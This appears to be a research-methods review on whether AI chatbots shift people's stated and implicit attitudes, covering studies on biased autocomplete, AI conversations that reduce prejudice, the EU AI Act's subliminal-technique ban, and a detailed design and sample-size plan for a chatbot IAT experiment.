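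The researchers also conclude that counter-stereotypic advice has less influence. In the second experiment, the choices of people who got stereotypical advice ended up with 46% of the bias in the advice. For counter-stereotypic advice, the figure was 29%, in the opposite direction. But people already favoured stereotypical traits before they got any advice, which gave the stereotypical advice a head start. Suppose their original bias was 10% of the bias in the advice. Then the movement was

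46 − 10 = 36 percentage points with stereotypical advice

29 + 10 = 39 percentage points with counter-stereotypic advice

so the two kinds of advice could have been about equally powerful.

The advice stayed on screen until people confirmed their choice, and they did no further round without it. A person in a hurry could click the highlighted words without changing their view of anyone. The experiments therefore show that people follow biased advice, but not that they still think differently once it is gone. Participants also answered questions about the AI at the end, but the researchers left those answers out of their analysis.

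### Conversations meant to reduce prejudice

Conversations provide some of the best evidence that an AI can change a stated attitude for more than a few minutes. Several experiments build on deep canvassing, in which campaigners have long, non-judgemental conversations with people about their experiences and values.

In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 US adults to talk with an AI about immigration or about smartphones. The two conversations had the same structure, so using a chatbot cannot by itself explain a difference between the groups. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice (d = −0.12) and increased support for policies that favour immigrants (d = 0.14). If the scores follow a bell curve, about 55% of the immigration group were less prejudiced than the average person in the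 smartphone group.

Five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100 (p = .005). If the scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, this is an effect of about −0.10 standard deviations, so most of the original effect had survived. Attitudes changed most when participants said they had no personal experience of immigration and the AI then told an immigrant's story. But the course of the conversations was not randomized, so the stories may not have caused the larger change.

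Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, assigned 2,877 people to about six exchanges with GPT-4o on transgender rights or to no conversation. They instructed the chatbot to appeal to each person's moral values, but it mostly talked about fairness regardless of those values. The researchers measured agreement with statements about transgender rights, willingness to take action such as signing a petition, and warmth towards transgender people. The table shows their estimates, corrected for dropout in two ways, with 95% intervals for the follow-up.

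| Outcome | Straight after | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with transgender rights (standard deviations) | 0.09 | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) |
| Willingness to act (standard deviations) | 0.23 | 0.04 (−0.08 to 0.17) |
| Warmth (0 to 100) | 3.9 | 1.7 (−0.7 to 4.7) |

Crabtree and colleagues report that the effects weakened considerably within a week. The effects on willingness to act and warmth did, but the estimate for agreement barely changed. It lost statistical significance because more than half of the participants did not return, making the estimate less precise.

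The effect on willingness to act was the largest at first, but most of it faded. The researchers had told the chatbot to end by suggesting action. In a published example, it asks whether the person might be interested in contacting lawmakers, and the person says yes. Someone who has just agreed to that will probably also say in the survey that they might sign a petition. The study did not record whether anyone signed one.

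Dropout is another problem. During the first session, 12.2% of the people assigned to the conversation left, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If those who left disliked the topic, the people who remained would have looked more favourable even without any persuasion by the chatbot. Correcting for known differences between the groups hardly changed the results, but under the researchers' worst-case assumptions about the people who left, only the effect on willingness to act stayed above zero, at 0.07.

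### Changing a belief and changing a prejudice

In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 US adults who believed at least one of six such theories. Some talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers had instructed to argue against the theory with facts. A control group talked with it about working from home. A third group also talked with it about working from home, then read that an AI had classified their belief as a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous.

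The factual conversation lowered people's confidence in the theory by 13.1 points out of 100 compared with the control group (d = 0.64), and by 9.3 points compared with the group that only read the message. But it did not significantly change how favourably participants as a whole saw Jews (0.95 points, p = .2). Among the 266 people who started with an unfavourable view, favourability rose by 7.3 points compared with the control group. So changing a belief about a group doesn't necessarily change the attitude towards that group, and measuring the belief can't replace measuring implicit attitudes.

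The researchers contacted everyone again after 35 to 44 days, and 896 people responded. They estimate that about half of each effect remained, based on the finding that people whose ratings had changed more during the experiment also differed more from their original ratings a month later. This method can produce evidence of a lasting effect where there is none. If someone in the control group accidentally gives too low a rating at the start and corrects it a few minutes later, their rating a month later will also be higher than the first one, even though no treatment has had a lasting effect.

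A direct comparison of the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. In that comparison, the effect on belief in the conspiracy theories was still significant after a month, but the effect on favourability among people who started with an unfavourable view was not. The change in belief therefore seems to have lasted, while the evidence for a lasting change in prejudice is weak.

### How far to trust what people report

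When people are asked directly about their attitudes, their answers contain less random error than IAT scores. In the 2026 study of racial attitudes by Axt and colleagues, self-reports also explained far more of the variation in discrimination than IAT scores did. Self-reports are easier to interpret too, because a researcher who finds that support for a policy has risen knows what has changed without needing a theory of why people press keys slowly.

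The drawback is a greater risk of demand effects. After a chatbot has spent several minutes defending transgender rights, participants know what the survey is about. Some may report more support out of politeness, or to avoid contradicting what they just told the chatbot.

In the study by Rabb and colleagues, the group that read only a message served as a test for demand effects. These people also learned that the researchers disapproved of their belief, but they got no evidence against it, and their confidence fell much less. Rabb and colleagues conclude that demand effects cannot explain their results, and cite two earlier papers that found very little sign of such effects in online survey experiments. Demand effects probably can't explain the whole difference, but they may explain part of it, because a short message is easier to ignore than a patient conversation partner who has answered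 every objection.

Delayed measurements also help, because someone who gave a polite answer on the day has less reason to repeat it weeks later. The five-week follow-up by Costello and colleagues therefore strengthens their case. The autocomplete experiments had no follow-up, but they included unrelated questions that made their purpose harder to guess. The experiment with the financial managers had neither a follow-up nor unrelated questions.

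### How to test whether people noticed

People can notice that an AI's suggestions lean one way and still think they were not affected. They can also notice that they have changed their mind but not know why. Asking participants only whether the AI was biased therefore can't establish whether they were aware of its influence.

Open questions at the end of a study are a particularly weak test. Participants may say nothing about an influence because they have forgotten it, don't think it relevant, don't want to seem gullible or want to get paid and leave. They may also feel that they changed their mind for good reasons, and not count this as being influenced. Suppose 30% of participants noticed the influence, but only one in five of them mentions it. Then

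0.30 × 0.20 = 6%

of participants mention it, and a researcher who takes silence as unawareness will wrongly report that 94% noticed nothing.

It is better to ask everyone whether the assistant pushed their opinion in a particular direction, and to ask soon after they have stated that opinion, because asking earlier could change it. People who used an unbiased version of the same assistant should answer the question too. If 15% of them say yes, a figure of 20% among users of the biased version is only weak evidence that those users noticed the bias.

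Researchers can also ask people to estimate the size of the influence. Suppose people who write without AI average 3.0 on a five-point scale, and people who use a biased assistant average 3.5. The users then estimate what they would have answered without it. If their estimates average 3.4, they have noticed

(3.5 − 3.4) / (3.5 − 3.0) = 20%

of the shift. If their estimates average 3.0, they know quite well how far it moved them as a group. The control group makes this calculation possible, because random assignment lets it stand in for what the users would have said. Paying people for accurate estimates would give them a reason to admit an influence that they find embarrassing. Even an accurate estimate would not prove that they had felt the influence, because they could work it out from what they know about persuasion.

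Excluding everyone who reports an influence and looking for an effect among the rest doesn't help much. Suppose 40 out of 100 people noticed the influence, but only 20 of them report it when asked. The remaining 80 people then include 20 who noticed it, or 25%. An effect in this group could come partly or entirely from those 20.

### The European ban on techniques "beyond a person's consciousness"

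Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour, or be intended to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

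A change in IAT scores would establish none of this. The autocomplete experiments come closer, but people could read every suggestion, so the technique was not subliminal, as flashing a picture too fast to see would be. A regulator might argue that a deliberately concealed slant is manipulative or deceptive, but would still have to show that it changed a decision. A half-point shift on an opinion scale does not show that.

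The most relevant experiment would randomly assign people to use a system with or without the technique. It would record a choice that matters to them, such as a purchase, and ask them to estimate how much the system affected it. Evidence of significant harm would usually have to come from real cases, because researchers cannot ethically cause it. People may not always have to be unaware of the technique, however. The Act's introductory text also mentions techniques that people know about but cannot resist, so an experiment in which warnings fail could be relevant.

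## Designing an experiment that could show a change

Suppose researchers want to know whether a month of ordinary chatbot use changes how strongly people associate men with careers and women with family. The simplest plan is to give volunteers an IAT, let them use a chatbot for four weeks and test them again. But practice alone would probably lower their scores. In the first of the two studies that Lai and colleagues published together in 2016, the control group received no intervention, yet its average D fell from 0.60 at the start to 0.54 at the end of the session and 0.44 about three days later. With a standard deviation of 0.40, the total drop was 0.4 standard deviations, as large as the effect of some of the best interventions.

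### Writing the claim as a comparison

"Ordinary chatbot use" could mean anything from asking for a recipe to talking through a divorce. The team has to say which system people will use, for what and for how long, who these people are, and whom it will compare them with. For example:

*Adults in the United States who spend four weeks using version X of an assistant for writing and advice about work and family will have a different average D on a gender–career IAT, three days after their last conversation, from similar adults who use the same assistant for help with their phones.*

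The team predicts a difference in either direction because an assistant may describe women as surgeons and men as stay-at-home fathers. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should run the planned tasks through the assistant a few hundred times and count how often women and men have jobs and how often they look after children. If the output neither follows nor reverses gender stereotypes, there is little reason to expect a shift, and a month-long experiment would reveal nothing about assistants whose output does either.

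The choice of participants also affects the result. The public cares about typical users, but many of them have already had hundreds of conversations with chatbots. For someone who has had 300 on similar subjects, 12 more add only 4%. People who rarely use chatbots would experience a bigger change in exposure, although part of their reaction may be to the novelty. The team could recruit people who use a chatbot less than once a week and limit its claim to them.

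The experiment should name one main comparison in advance. Otherwise the conclusion may depend on which comparison group the researchers pick afterwards, as it did in the second image-generator study by Sim and colleagues.

### Choosing comparison groups

The most important comparison is with the baseline condition, where people use the same assistant just as often on an unrelated subject. If the main group scores differently, the cause can't be the assistant's novelty, the hours of typing or the researchers' attention, because both groups had those. Recipes may not be neutral enough as the unrelated subject, because the assistant may bring up mothers' cooking. Costello and colleagues used smartphones as the unrelated subject in their experiment on immigration, and that would work here too because answers about phones mention few people.

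A third group can read the same content without a chatbot. Each member gets the answers that one person in the main group received, presented as short articles with no mention of AI. If both groups change equally, the content alone was enough to cause the change. If only the main group changes, either the conversation or the knowledge that an AI wrote the answers mattered, and separating those two would take another group. Human advisers could instead answer the participants' questions. That is closer to what people would do without a chatbot, but the advisers would give different answers, so a difference between the groups could come from the content.

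The fourth group only takes the tests. It is the right comparison for asking whether people would be different if they had not used a chatbot at all. It can also reveal an effect of chatbot use that is the same whatever the topic, which comparing the first two groups would miss. But a difference from this group could have many causes, including screen time.

The team also can't easily stop participants from using other chatbots. Suppose 90% of the main group complete the agreed conversations, while 40% of the group without exposure discuss similar subjects with a chatbot of their own. The groups then differ in exposure by only 50 percentage points, and a true effect of 0.10 standard deviations would show up as 0.05. The team should ask all participants every week which other chatbots they used. If it can afford only two groups, it should keep the main group and the baseline condition.

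### Free conversation or a script

In a scripted experiment, everyone reads the same answers. The researchers know exactly what they are testing and can change one feature at a time, for example by swapping the names of the mother and the father in a story. But people don't normally use chatbots this way, so a null result might only mean that they skim answers to questions they didn't ask.

Letting participants talk freely with the AI is realistic, but the answers each person reads depend partly on what they ask. A woman who asks about returning to work after having a baby will get different answers from a man who asks about getting a promotion. If people who received more stereotypical answers have higher bias scores at the end, they may have asked more stereotypical questions because they already held the stereotype. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but it doesn't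 do the same for people within a group who got different answers.

A middle course is to steer the assistant with hidden instructions. A random half of the main group would use a version that mostly gives the jobs in its examples to men, and the other half would use one that divides them equally between men and women. This randomly assigns the content while still letting participants converse freely. However, it tests an assistant that the researchers set up, while the question was about ordinary use.

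To test whether an AI assistant shifts people's hidden attitudes, the team should leave the assistant as it is and set only the tasks. Participants choose three tasks a week from a list of 40, such as drafting a reference for a colleague, planning a week with two working parents or writing a bedtime story, and ask the assistant for help in their own words. If their attitude scores change, the next experiment can use steered or scripted versions of the assistant to find out why.

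### Whether to measure beforehand

A test before the month starts, or pretest, lets researchers account for each person's starting score. They can also use it to check whether the people who later drop out already differed from those who stay. But a pretest gives people practice, and they may guess from it what the study is about.

Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, measured both sides of this trade-off for stated opinions. They repeated six well-known political experiments with 13,163 US adults. In each experiment, they randomly assigned people to answer the outcome question either only after the treatment or both before and after it. Asking beforehand shrank the effects by about 20% on average. In the three experiments that compared separate groups, as this one would, it also reduced the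 standard error by 31% to 48%. Jordan and colleagues conclude that the gain in precision usually outweighs the slight reduction in the effects.

That advice does not carry over easily to the IAT, because the gain depends on how well the first score predicts the second. If the two correlate at r, a pretest multiplies the standard error by

√(1 − r²)

In the larger 2016 study by Lai and colleagues, stated racial preferences in the two sessions correlated at .86, which would cut the standard error by 49%. The first two IAT scores correlated at only .25, which would cut it by 3%. That test was short, and most students went through an intervention between the two tests, but even a correlation of .50 would cut the standard error by only 13%. If a pretest also shrank the effect on the IAT by 20%, the ratio of effect to error would change by a factor of

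0.80 / 0.87 ≈ 0.92

so the team would be slightly worse off than without a pretest. Nobody seems to have measured whether it does shrink IAT effects. The loss may be smaller than for opinions, since people can repeat an earlier answer more easily than an earlier response time.

The wording of the early questions also matters. Christiani, Kelly and Morgan (2026), in *Measuring racial attitudes pre-treatment in survey experiments*, compared asking nothing beforehand with three sets of questions about race. Two sets measured racial resentment, and the third asked people directly whether they endorsed stereotypes. The researchers found no widespread bias in the results of the later experiments, but they found some after the stereotype questions. They worry that blunt questions bring racial attitudes to mind in every group, including the control group, which can push the measured effect towards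 zero. Albertson and Jessee (2022) likewise found little evidence that racial resentment questions changed the result of a classic experiment on welfare spending.

These studies dealt with race and stated opinions, so they are only a rough guide. Still, a question such as "Are women more suited to family life than men?" is the kind that caused problems. The team should save such questions for the end and begin with neutral ones, like age, education and previous chatbot use.

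### The Solomon four-group design

Researchers who don't want to guess whether a pretest does harm can find out within the experiment. In the Solomon four-group design, which dates from 1949, chance decides both who gets the treatment and who takes a pretest. Trochim, in *Hybrid Experimental Designs*, describes it as a way to treat testing as a second factor in the experiment. Suppose the average D scores after the month are:

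| | Pretest | No pretest |
|---|---|---|
| Work and family | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Phones | 0.36 | 0.40 |

People who took the pretest score 0.04 lower in both rows, probably because of practice. This doesn't distort the result, since the two chatbot groups differ by 0.05 in either column. To see whether the pretest changed the chatbot's effect, the researchers subtract one difference from the other:

(0.41 − 0.36) − (0.45 − 0.40) = 0

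If the figure in the top left were 0.36 instead, the chatbot would have affected only people who had not taken the pretest. Perhaps the others recognised the subject when it came up in conversation and became wary.

Everyone still counts towards the main comparison, so the design needs few additional people, if any. It is much worse at showing that a pretest is harmless, because that depends on the difference between the effect with a pretest and the effect without one. Each of these effects is estimated from half of the people, and their errors combine, so the standard error of the difference is twice that of the overall effect.

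In the first 2016 study by Lai and colleagues, two thirds of the students took a pretest, and the researchers found no evidence that it changed how well the interventions worked. But only 40 people in the control group had skipped it. Even if we combine all nine interventions, the margin of error for the pretest's influence is about 0.4 standard deviations. That is roughly the size of the interventions' average effect, so the pretest could have halved that effect without the researchers detecting it.

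For the chatbot experiment, a random half of each group should take a pretest two weeks before the conversations start. Everyone should first take a warm-up IAT on flowers and insects. Having taken one IAT lowers later scores almost as much as having taken several, so most of the practice effect should occur before the tests that count. The team can also alternate between two versions of the test with different pictures, words, labels and background colours, as Lai and colleagues did.

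### An IAT and a second indirect measure

The IAT should measure the association named in the claim. On the gender–career test, people sort male and female names together with words such as "salary" and "wedding". The family words should be about as pleasant as the career words, and the names should not have come up often in the conversations. The team should use the full-length version and record the time and accuracy of every response, so it can later check for changes in response caution.

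A second indirect measure is useful if its weaknesses differ from the first's. One candidate is evaluative priming, which measures how much a face speeds up or slows down people's judgement of the next word as pleasant or unpleasant. *Evaluative versus Conceptual Judgments in Automatic Stereotyping and Prejudice* (Wittenbrink, Judd and Park, 2001) investigated whether the kind of judgement could explain conflicting results from such tasks. To measure a stereotype, it makes more sense to ask what the item means than whether it is pleasant. In the Weapon Identification Task, one of the three tasks that Laukenmann and Calanchini compared, a Black or white man's face appears, and the person has to ignore it and say whether the next picture shows a gun or a tool. In the chatbot experiment, a man's or woman's face would come before "salary" or "nursery", and the person would press one key for work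 and another for home.

Priming avoids one problem with the IAT, because people don't have to sort faces while keeping two rules in mind. But it still relies on speed or errors, and it is noisier. Its retest reliability is .26, so a true effect of d = 0.20 would appear as 0.10, compared with 0.14 on the IAT.

The Affect Misattribution Procedure scores people's answers rather than their speed. In the usual version, people see a face for a fraction of a second, then an unfamiliar symbol, such as a Chinese character, and say whether the symbol is more or less pleasant than average. They try to ignore the face but tend to transfer their reaction to it onto the symbol. To measure a stereotype, the team could instead ask them to guess whether the symbol's meaning relates to work or home. If they guess "home" 56% of the time after women's faces and 48% after men's, the score is 8 percentage points.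 Someone who only becomes slower and more careful has no reason to answer differently.

*The Affect Misattribution Procedure Revisited*, however, reports three experiments in which small changes to the response options cancelled the procedure's effect or even reversed it. The proposed explanation is that people turn the task into a yes-or-no question, "Is it pleasant?", and a pleasant picture makes them more likely to answer "yes". The team should therefore offer "work" and "home" as equal options, never "home: yes or no". It should also try out the new version on other people first, because most of what researchers know about the procedure comes from judgements of pleasantness.

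### The dispute about awareness

Payne and colleagues, who introduced the procedure in 2005, thought that people fail to prevent the effect because they are unaware of it. In *Reporting Intentional Rating of the Primes Predicts Priming Effects*, Bar-Anan and Nosek found a larger effect in people who said they had deliberately rated the pictures instead of the symbols. For those people, the task may have worked much like a questionnaire. In 2023, Hughes, Cummins and Hussey found larger effects when people said the picture had influenced their answer.

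Defenders of the procedure reply that people may infer afterwards, from their own answers, that they were influenced. Someone who saw a pleasant picture and then called the symbol pleasant would naturally conclude that the picture had influenced them. Seven later experiments with 2,350 people support this explanation. The same pattern appeared when participants judged whether a picture had influenced somebody else, and when the picture came only after the response, too late to have influenced it.

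These results make self-reports of influence a poor guide to what happened in people's minds, but they don't prove that people are unaware of the influence. Some people also seem able to control the effect. When researchers offered participants an incentive to avoid it, some reduced it to almost nothing while others showed it in full.

The chatbot team can use this task, but should not describe its results as unconscious. If scores on both the IAT and this task shift in the same direction, response caution is an unlikely explanation. If only the IAT scores shift, caution could still explain the change. If only the scores on this task shift, some participants may have answered deliberately.

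The team should not expect the same people to score high on both tasks. Ito and colleagues found in 2015 that estimates of automatic racial bias from three indirect tasks correlated at only .02 to .16. The experiment needs to test whether the main group's average changes on both tasks, which can happen even if the two sets of scores are unrelated.

### Direct questions and behaviour

The direct questions should cover the same association as the IAT, such as how strongly a person connects careers with men or with women. The team should separately ask how participants think things ought to be. Someone who has just learned from a chatbot that most part-time workers are women may change their answer to the first question but not the second. Without direct questions, the team could not tell whether a shift appears only on indirect measures or is one people would willingly report.

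To measure behaviour, researchers could ask participants whether they would promote a man or a woman. This is cheap, but the choice has no real consequences. It would be better to have participants choose which of two real applicants should receive a small training grant, and to pay out some of the grants. Researchers must assign the names on the applications at random, so that each application has a man's name for some participants and a woman's name for others.

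One choice per person is not enough. Suppose a single choice has a reliability of only .05, because the applications differ in so many other ways. The average of 20 such choices has a reliability of

(20 × 0.05) / (1 + 19 × 0.05) ≈ .51

about as good as an IAT. The pairs should also include applications that clearly differ in quality. If participants choose the weaker one half the time, they are not reading.

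Participants should make the choices first, then complete the indirect measures, and then answer the direct questions, because each step reveals more about the purpose of the study than the one before.

### Timing and dropout

An immediate test has the best chance of finding an effect. A test after several weeks shows whether the effect lasts, though by then fewer people will take part.

The effects of the 2016 interventions had faded within three days, so the main test should take place three days after the last conversation. Only a random third of each group should also take an IAT immediately after that conversation, so that the others come to the main test without having recently done the same task. Everyone should take the tests again after six weeks. The team should close access to its assistant when the month ends and keep asking participants about their use of other chatbots, because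 continued use could otherwise explain a difference at six weeks.

The software should also enforce the schedule. In the first 2016 study, an error sent students at one university the links to both sessions at once. Fourteen people took the second session before the first, and 91 took it less than an hour after the first.

Dropout is a greater danger over a month than over a few days. In the second study by Lai and colleagues, 92% of the students came back, and the rate did not differ between the groups. A month of chatbot tasks asks far more of people, and those who leave one group may differ from those who leave another. Suppose each group has 100 people, of whom 20 have an average D of 0.20 and the other 80 an average of 0.45, so that the overall average is 0.40. In the main group, 15 of the 20 find the assistant's answers sexist and quit. The average of those who remain is

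(5 × 0.20 + 80 × 0.45) / 85 ≈ 0.435

so the group's score has risen by almost 0.04, although nobody's association has changed. With a standard deviation of 0.40, that is an effect of about d = 0.09.

The best protection against dropout is to invite everyone to the final tests, including people who stopped using the assistant in the first week, and to pay for the tests separately from the conversations. A trial week of short daily questionnaires before random assignment would also screen out people who are unlikely to stay. Attention checks belong in that week too, because excluding people for failing one after the conversations have begun may remove different kinds of people from each group and undo the random assignment.

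Unequal dropout rates can bias the comparison between groups, but so can equal rates if different kinds of people leave each group. The team should therefore compare the people who dropped out of each group on age, education and, where available, pretest scores.

### Keeping the purpose hidden

Participants who spend a month discussing work and family and then sort women's names with "career" will often guess what the study is about. Telling them at the start would be simpler and avoid deception, but some would then try to produce the expected result or prove it wrong. A cover story makes this less likely. The researchers could truthfully say they are studying how people use an assistant over time and how they perform on several timed tasks, without mentioning gender. The gender–career IAT would be one of three IATs. Colleagues could separately invite participants to choose between grant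 applicants, under a different project name. An ethics committee has to approve this, and the researchers should tell participants the full purpose at the end.

At the end of the last session, participants should say what they think the study was about, first in their own words and then by choosing from a list of plausible purposes, because an open question alone would miss many suspicions. If 35% of the main group and 10% of the baseline group choose gender stereotypes from the list, a demand effect is a serious possibility. The team should report the result with everyone included. The main group's conversations may have led people to guess correctly, and dropping those who did would make the groups less comparable.

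Deliberate responding can also show in the scores. In the second study, Lai and colleagues told some students how to fake the test. Those students' scores had a standard deviation of 0.74, compared with 0.40 in the control group, probably because some followed the instructions much better than others. An unusually wide spread in the main group would therefore be a reason to check for deliberate responding.

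### Recording what the AI said

Companies often update chatbots without changing their names, so participants who start using a public app in March may talk to a different model from those who start in May. A safer choice is a fixed version accessed through the developer's programming interface, or a model whose weights are public, which other researchers can run again years later. A team that chooses the public app because it is closer to ordinary use should recruit all groups at the same time and check whether the effect changes with the starting date.

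The team should record the exact model version, the hidden instructions, the settings that control randomness, and whether the assistant could search the web or remember earlier conversations. Memory matters because an assistant that knows a user has children may bring them up when the user asks for career advice. The team should also save every transcript, with the participants' consent, and remove personal details before sharing the transcripts.

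The transcripts show whether the exposure happened. Coders who don't know a participant's test scores can count how many men and women appear in paid work and in caring roles, and check whether the assistant gives different advice to fathers and mothers. Another language model can do most of the counting if people check a sample. Costello and colleagues used one to help code their conversations about immigration. In the chatbot experiment, the coders might find that 52% of the workers in the main group's answers were men. Unchanged scores would then be unsurprising, and they would be little evidence about assistants with a stronger lean. The coders also need to check the baseline transcripts, because some people may have talked to the assistant about their marriages instead of their phones.

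The experiment also needs varied material. If everyone in the main group read the same story about a heroic female surgeon, that story alone might explain a change in scores. With 40 tasks and different answers each time, no single text can account for much of the change. The names in the IAT, the faces in the second task and the grant applications need to vary for the same reason. If the effect disappears when the researchers leave out one task or one pair of applicants, they have learned about that item rather than about chatbots.

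### The finished protocol

| Step | What the team does | Sign of trouble in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Names one assistant, one group of people and one main comparison in advance | The conclusion depends on which comparison group the team uses |
| Pilot | Runs the 40 tasks through the assistant and counts men and women in each role | The output has no lean in either direction |
| Participants | Recruits adults who use chatbots less than once a week; runs a trial week with attention checks | Many people quit soon after random assignment |
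| Before the month | Gives everyone a warm-up IAT and a random half of each group a gender–career IAT, two weeks ahead | The chatbot's effect differs between people with and without the pretest |
| Main group | Holds three free conversations a week on work and family for four weeks | Few conversations take place, or they stray from the subject |
| Baseline condition | Holds as many conversations with the same assistant about phones | Work, family or gender keeps coming up |
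| Plain-text group | Reads the main group's answers as articles, with no mention of AI | People open the articles but don't read them |
| Group without exposure | Takes only the tests | Many members use other chatbots for similar subjects |
| Straight after the month | Gives a random third of each group a gender–career IAT | An effect appears here but is gone three days later |
| Three days later | Has people choose grant applicants in a seemingly separate study, then gives the IAT, the work-or-home version of the Affect Misattribution Procedure and direct questions | Only the IAT shifts, or responses in one pairing become slower and more accurate |
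| Six weeks later | Repeats the measures, with everyone invited | Different kinds of people are missing from each group |
| End of the last session | Asks everyone to guess the purpose, then explains it | The main group guesses correctly far more often, or its D scores are unusually spread out |
| Records | Saves the model version, instructions, settings and transcripts | The effect depends on the starting date or on a single task |

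## How many people to test and how to analyse the results

The chatbot experiment needs enough people for the team to tell a real difference between two groups from one produced by chance. The number depends mostly on the smallest effect the team wants to be able to detect.

### The sample-size formula

If two groups have n people each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about √(2/n) standard deviations. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass that threshold only half the time, because chance lowers the result as often as it raises it. To pass 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

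d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.68 / d²

Statisticians call the 80% the study's power. A pretest can reduce the numbers, depending on how strongly it correlates with the final score (r):

| Effect d | People per group, no pretest | Pretest with r = .25 | Pretest with r = .50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 174 | 163 | 131 |
| 0.20 | 392 | 368 | 294 |
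| 0.10 | 1,568 | 1,470 | 1,176 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. Lakens points out in *Sample Size Justification* that 80% power has no solid justification beyond habit. At that power, a study will miss a true effect of the size it was designed to detect one time in five. Detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations with 90% power takes about 525 people per group, compared with 392 for 80% power.

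The table counts only people whose scores the team can analyse. If 20% drop out, the team has to recruit 392 / 0.8 = 490 people per group. The table's effect sizes are for the observed score. If the test has a reliability of .50, detecting an effect of 0.20 on the underlying association takes about twice as many people as the table lists.

### What a pretest saves

Adjusting the final scores for the pretest multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. With r = .50, the study needs a quarter fewer people. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, found an average of .50 for health questionnaires, based on 464 correlations from 20 trials. The correlation fell as the time between measurements grew. For a full-length IAT, .50 is a reasonable hope, though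 the correlation for Lai and colleagues' shortened version was only .25.

Many researchers instead subtract each person's first score from their second and compare the changes. This multiplies the sample size needed without a pretest by 2 − 2r, where r is the correlation between the two scores. With r = .50, subtraction doesn't reduce the sample at all. With r = .25, the factor is 1.5, so detecting an effect of 0.20 takes 588 people per group, compared with 392 if the team had ignored the pretest. Subtraction adds all the noise in the first score to the noise in the second, whereas adjustment uses the first score only as far as it predicts the second.

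In the chatbot experiment, only a random half of each group takes the pretest. If pretest and posttest scores correlate at r = .50, this lowers the sample size needed to detect an effect of 0.20 from 392 to about 336.

### Why not to plan for the published average

To use the formula, the team has to choose a value for d. The average effect in earlier studies is usually too high to use.

Suppose the true effect is 0.20 and many teams test 50 people per group. Their results are significant only if the observed effect is about 0.4 or more, which happens in about 17% of the studies. The average effect in those studies is about 0.50. If journals publish only the significant results, the next team will expect an effect of 0.50 and test 63 people per group. It will have about a 20% chance of detecting the true effect.

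*Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power* covers 3,801 papers in psychology and cognitive neuroscience. The median effect was 0.93 among significant results and 0.24 among the others. Some of that gap is expected because large effects are more likely to be significant. Replications are better evidence that published effects are inflated. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (Brysbaert, 2019) cites a project that repeated 28 studies and found an average effect of 0.15, compared with 0.60 in the originals. A study planned to detect an effect of 0.60 would have 44 people per group, far fewer than the 697 needed to detect 0.15.

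A small pilot study can show whether the software works and whether people finish the tasks, but it is too small to estimate an effect precisely. With 20 people per group, the 95% interval extends about 0.6 in each direction, so an observed effect of 0.30 is compatible with anything from −0.3 to 0.9.

The team should test enough people to detect the smallest effect it considers important. An IAT shift of 0.20 would change about 13 of every 1,000 choices between a man and a woman, by the generous estimate in the discussion of behaviour. The team might decide that any smaller shift is unimportant, or that a shift of 0.10 matters because so many people use chatbots. It has to justify its threshold before it sees the data.

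If the budget allows only 150 people per group, the team should calculate what size of effect the study can reliably detect. Lakens calls this a sensitivity analysis. With groups of this size, the study has 80% power to detect an effect of 0.32 standard deviations, and observed differences below about 0.23 standard deviations will not be statistically significant.

### A plan with 70 students

The registered report by Manfredi and colleagues on planned conversations with a Black or a white AI avatar shows how easily a sample-size calculation can go wrong. For a registered report, a journal reviews the study plan before the researchers collect data, which makes it harder to leave a disappointing result unpublished.

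Manfredi and colleagues based the sample on an effect of d = 0.36, which they entered into a power calculator as f = 0.18. The calculator asked for 64 people. The conversion f = d/2 is correct for two groups that researchers measure once. But for a comparison of how much two groups change, the calculator takes an f of 0.18 to mean that the changes differ by

4 × 0.18 = 0.72 standard deviations

We can check this with the formula. Comparing changes with r = .50 is as precise as having no pretest, so 32 people per group can detect

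2.8 × √(2/32) = 0.70

Detecting an effect size of 0.36 with the planned comparison would take about 121 people per group, or 91 if the researchers adjusted for the pretest. Brysbaert warns that a calculator may give two groups of 27 for a "typical" effect, but that is enough only if the two groups change in opposite directions. If only one group changes, the study needs about 100 people in each.

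Even with 35 people per group and the more efficient adjustment, the smallest reliably detectable effect is

2.8 × √(0.75 × 2/35) ≈ 0.58

The planned analysis is less sensitive than that. It compares changes and requires p ≤ 0.0125 to correct for testing several outcomes. This raises the detectable effect to about 0.80. If the true effect is 0.36, the study has roughly a one in six chance of finding it.

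The figure of 0.36 is also optimistic. It matches the average in *Allport Meets Internet*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Imperato and colleagues on online contact between groups. Experiments alone averaged 0.29, while surveys averaged 0.46, perhaps because less prejudiced people seek out more contact. All 29 results came from rating scales or single questions, so they are weak evidence of how far an IAT score would move.

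Manfredi and colleagues write that an effect of 0.25 to 0.36 or more would count as a positive outcome. With their sample and threshold, however, the observed effect has to be about 0.60 to be significant, so they could get the result they hope for and be unable to distinguish it from chance.

The measures are better. Students take a standard seven-block race IAT and answer direct questions before the conversations, afterwards and again a week later. But the main analysis covers only the first two occasions, so the plan doesn't specify how to test whether a change lasted. The researchers also acknowledge that they have no group without contact. If scores fall equally in both groups, practice with the test could explain it.

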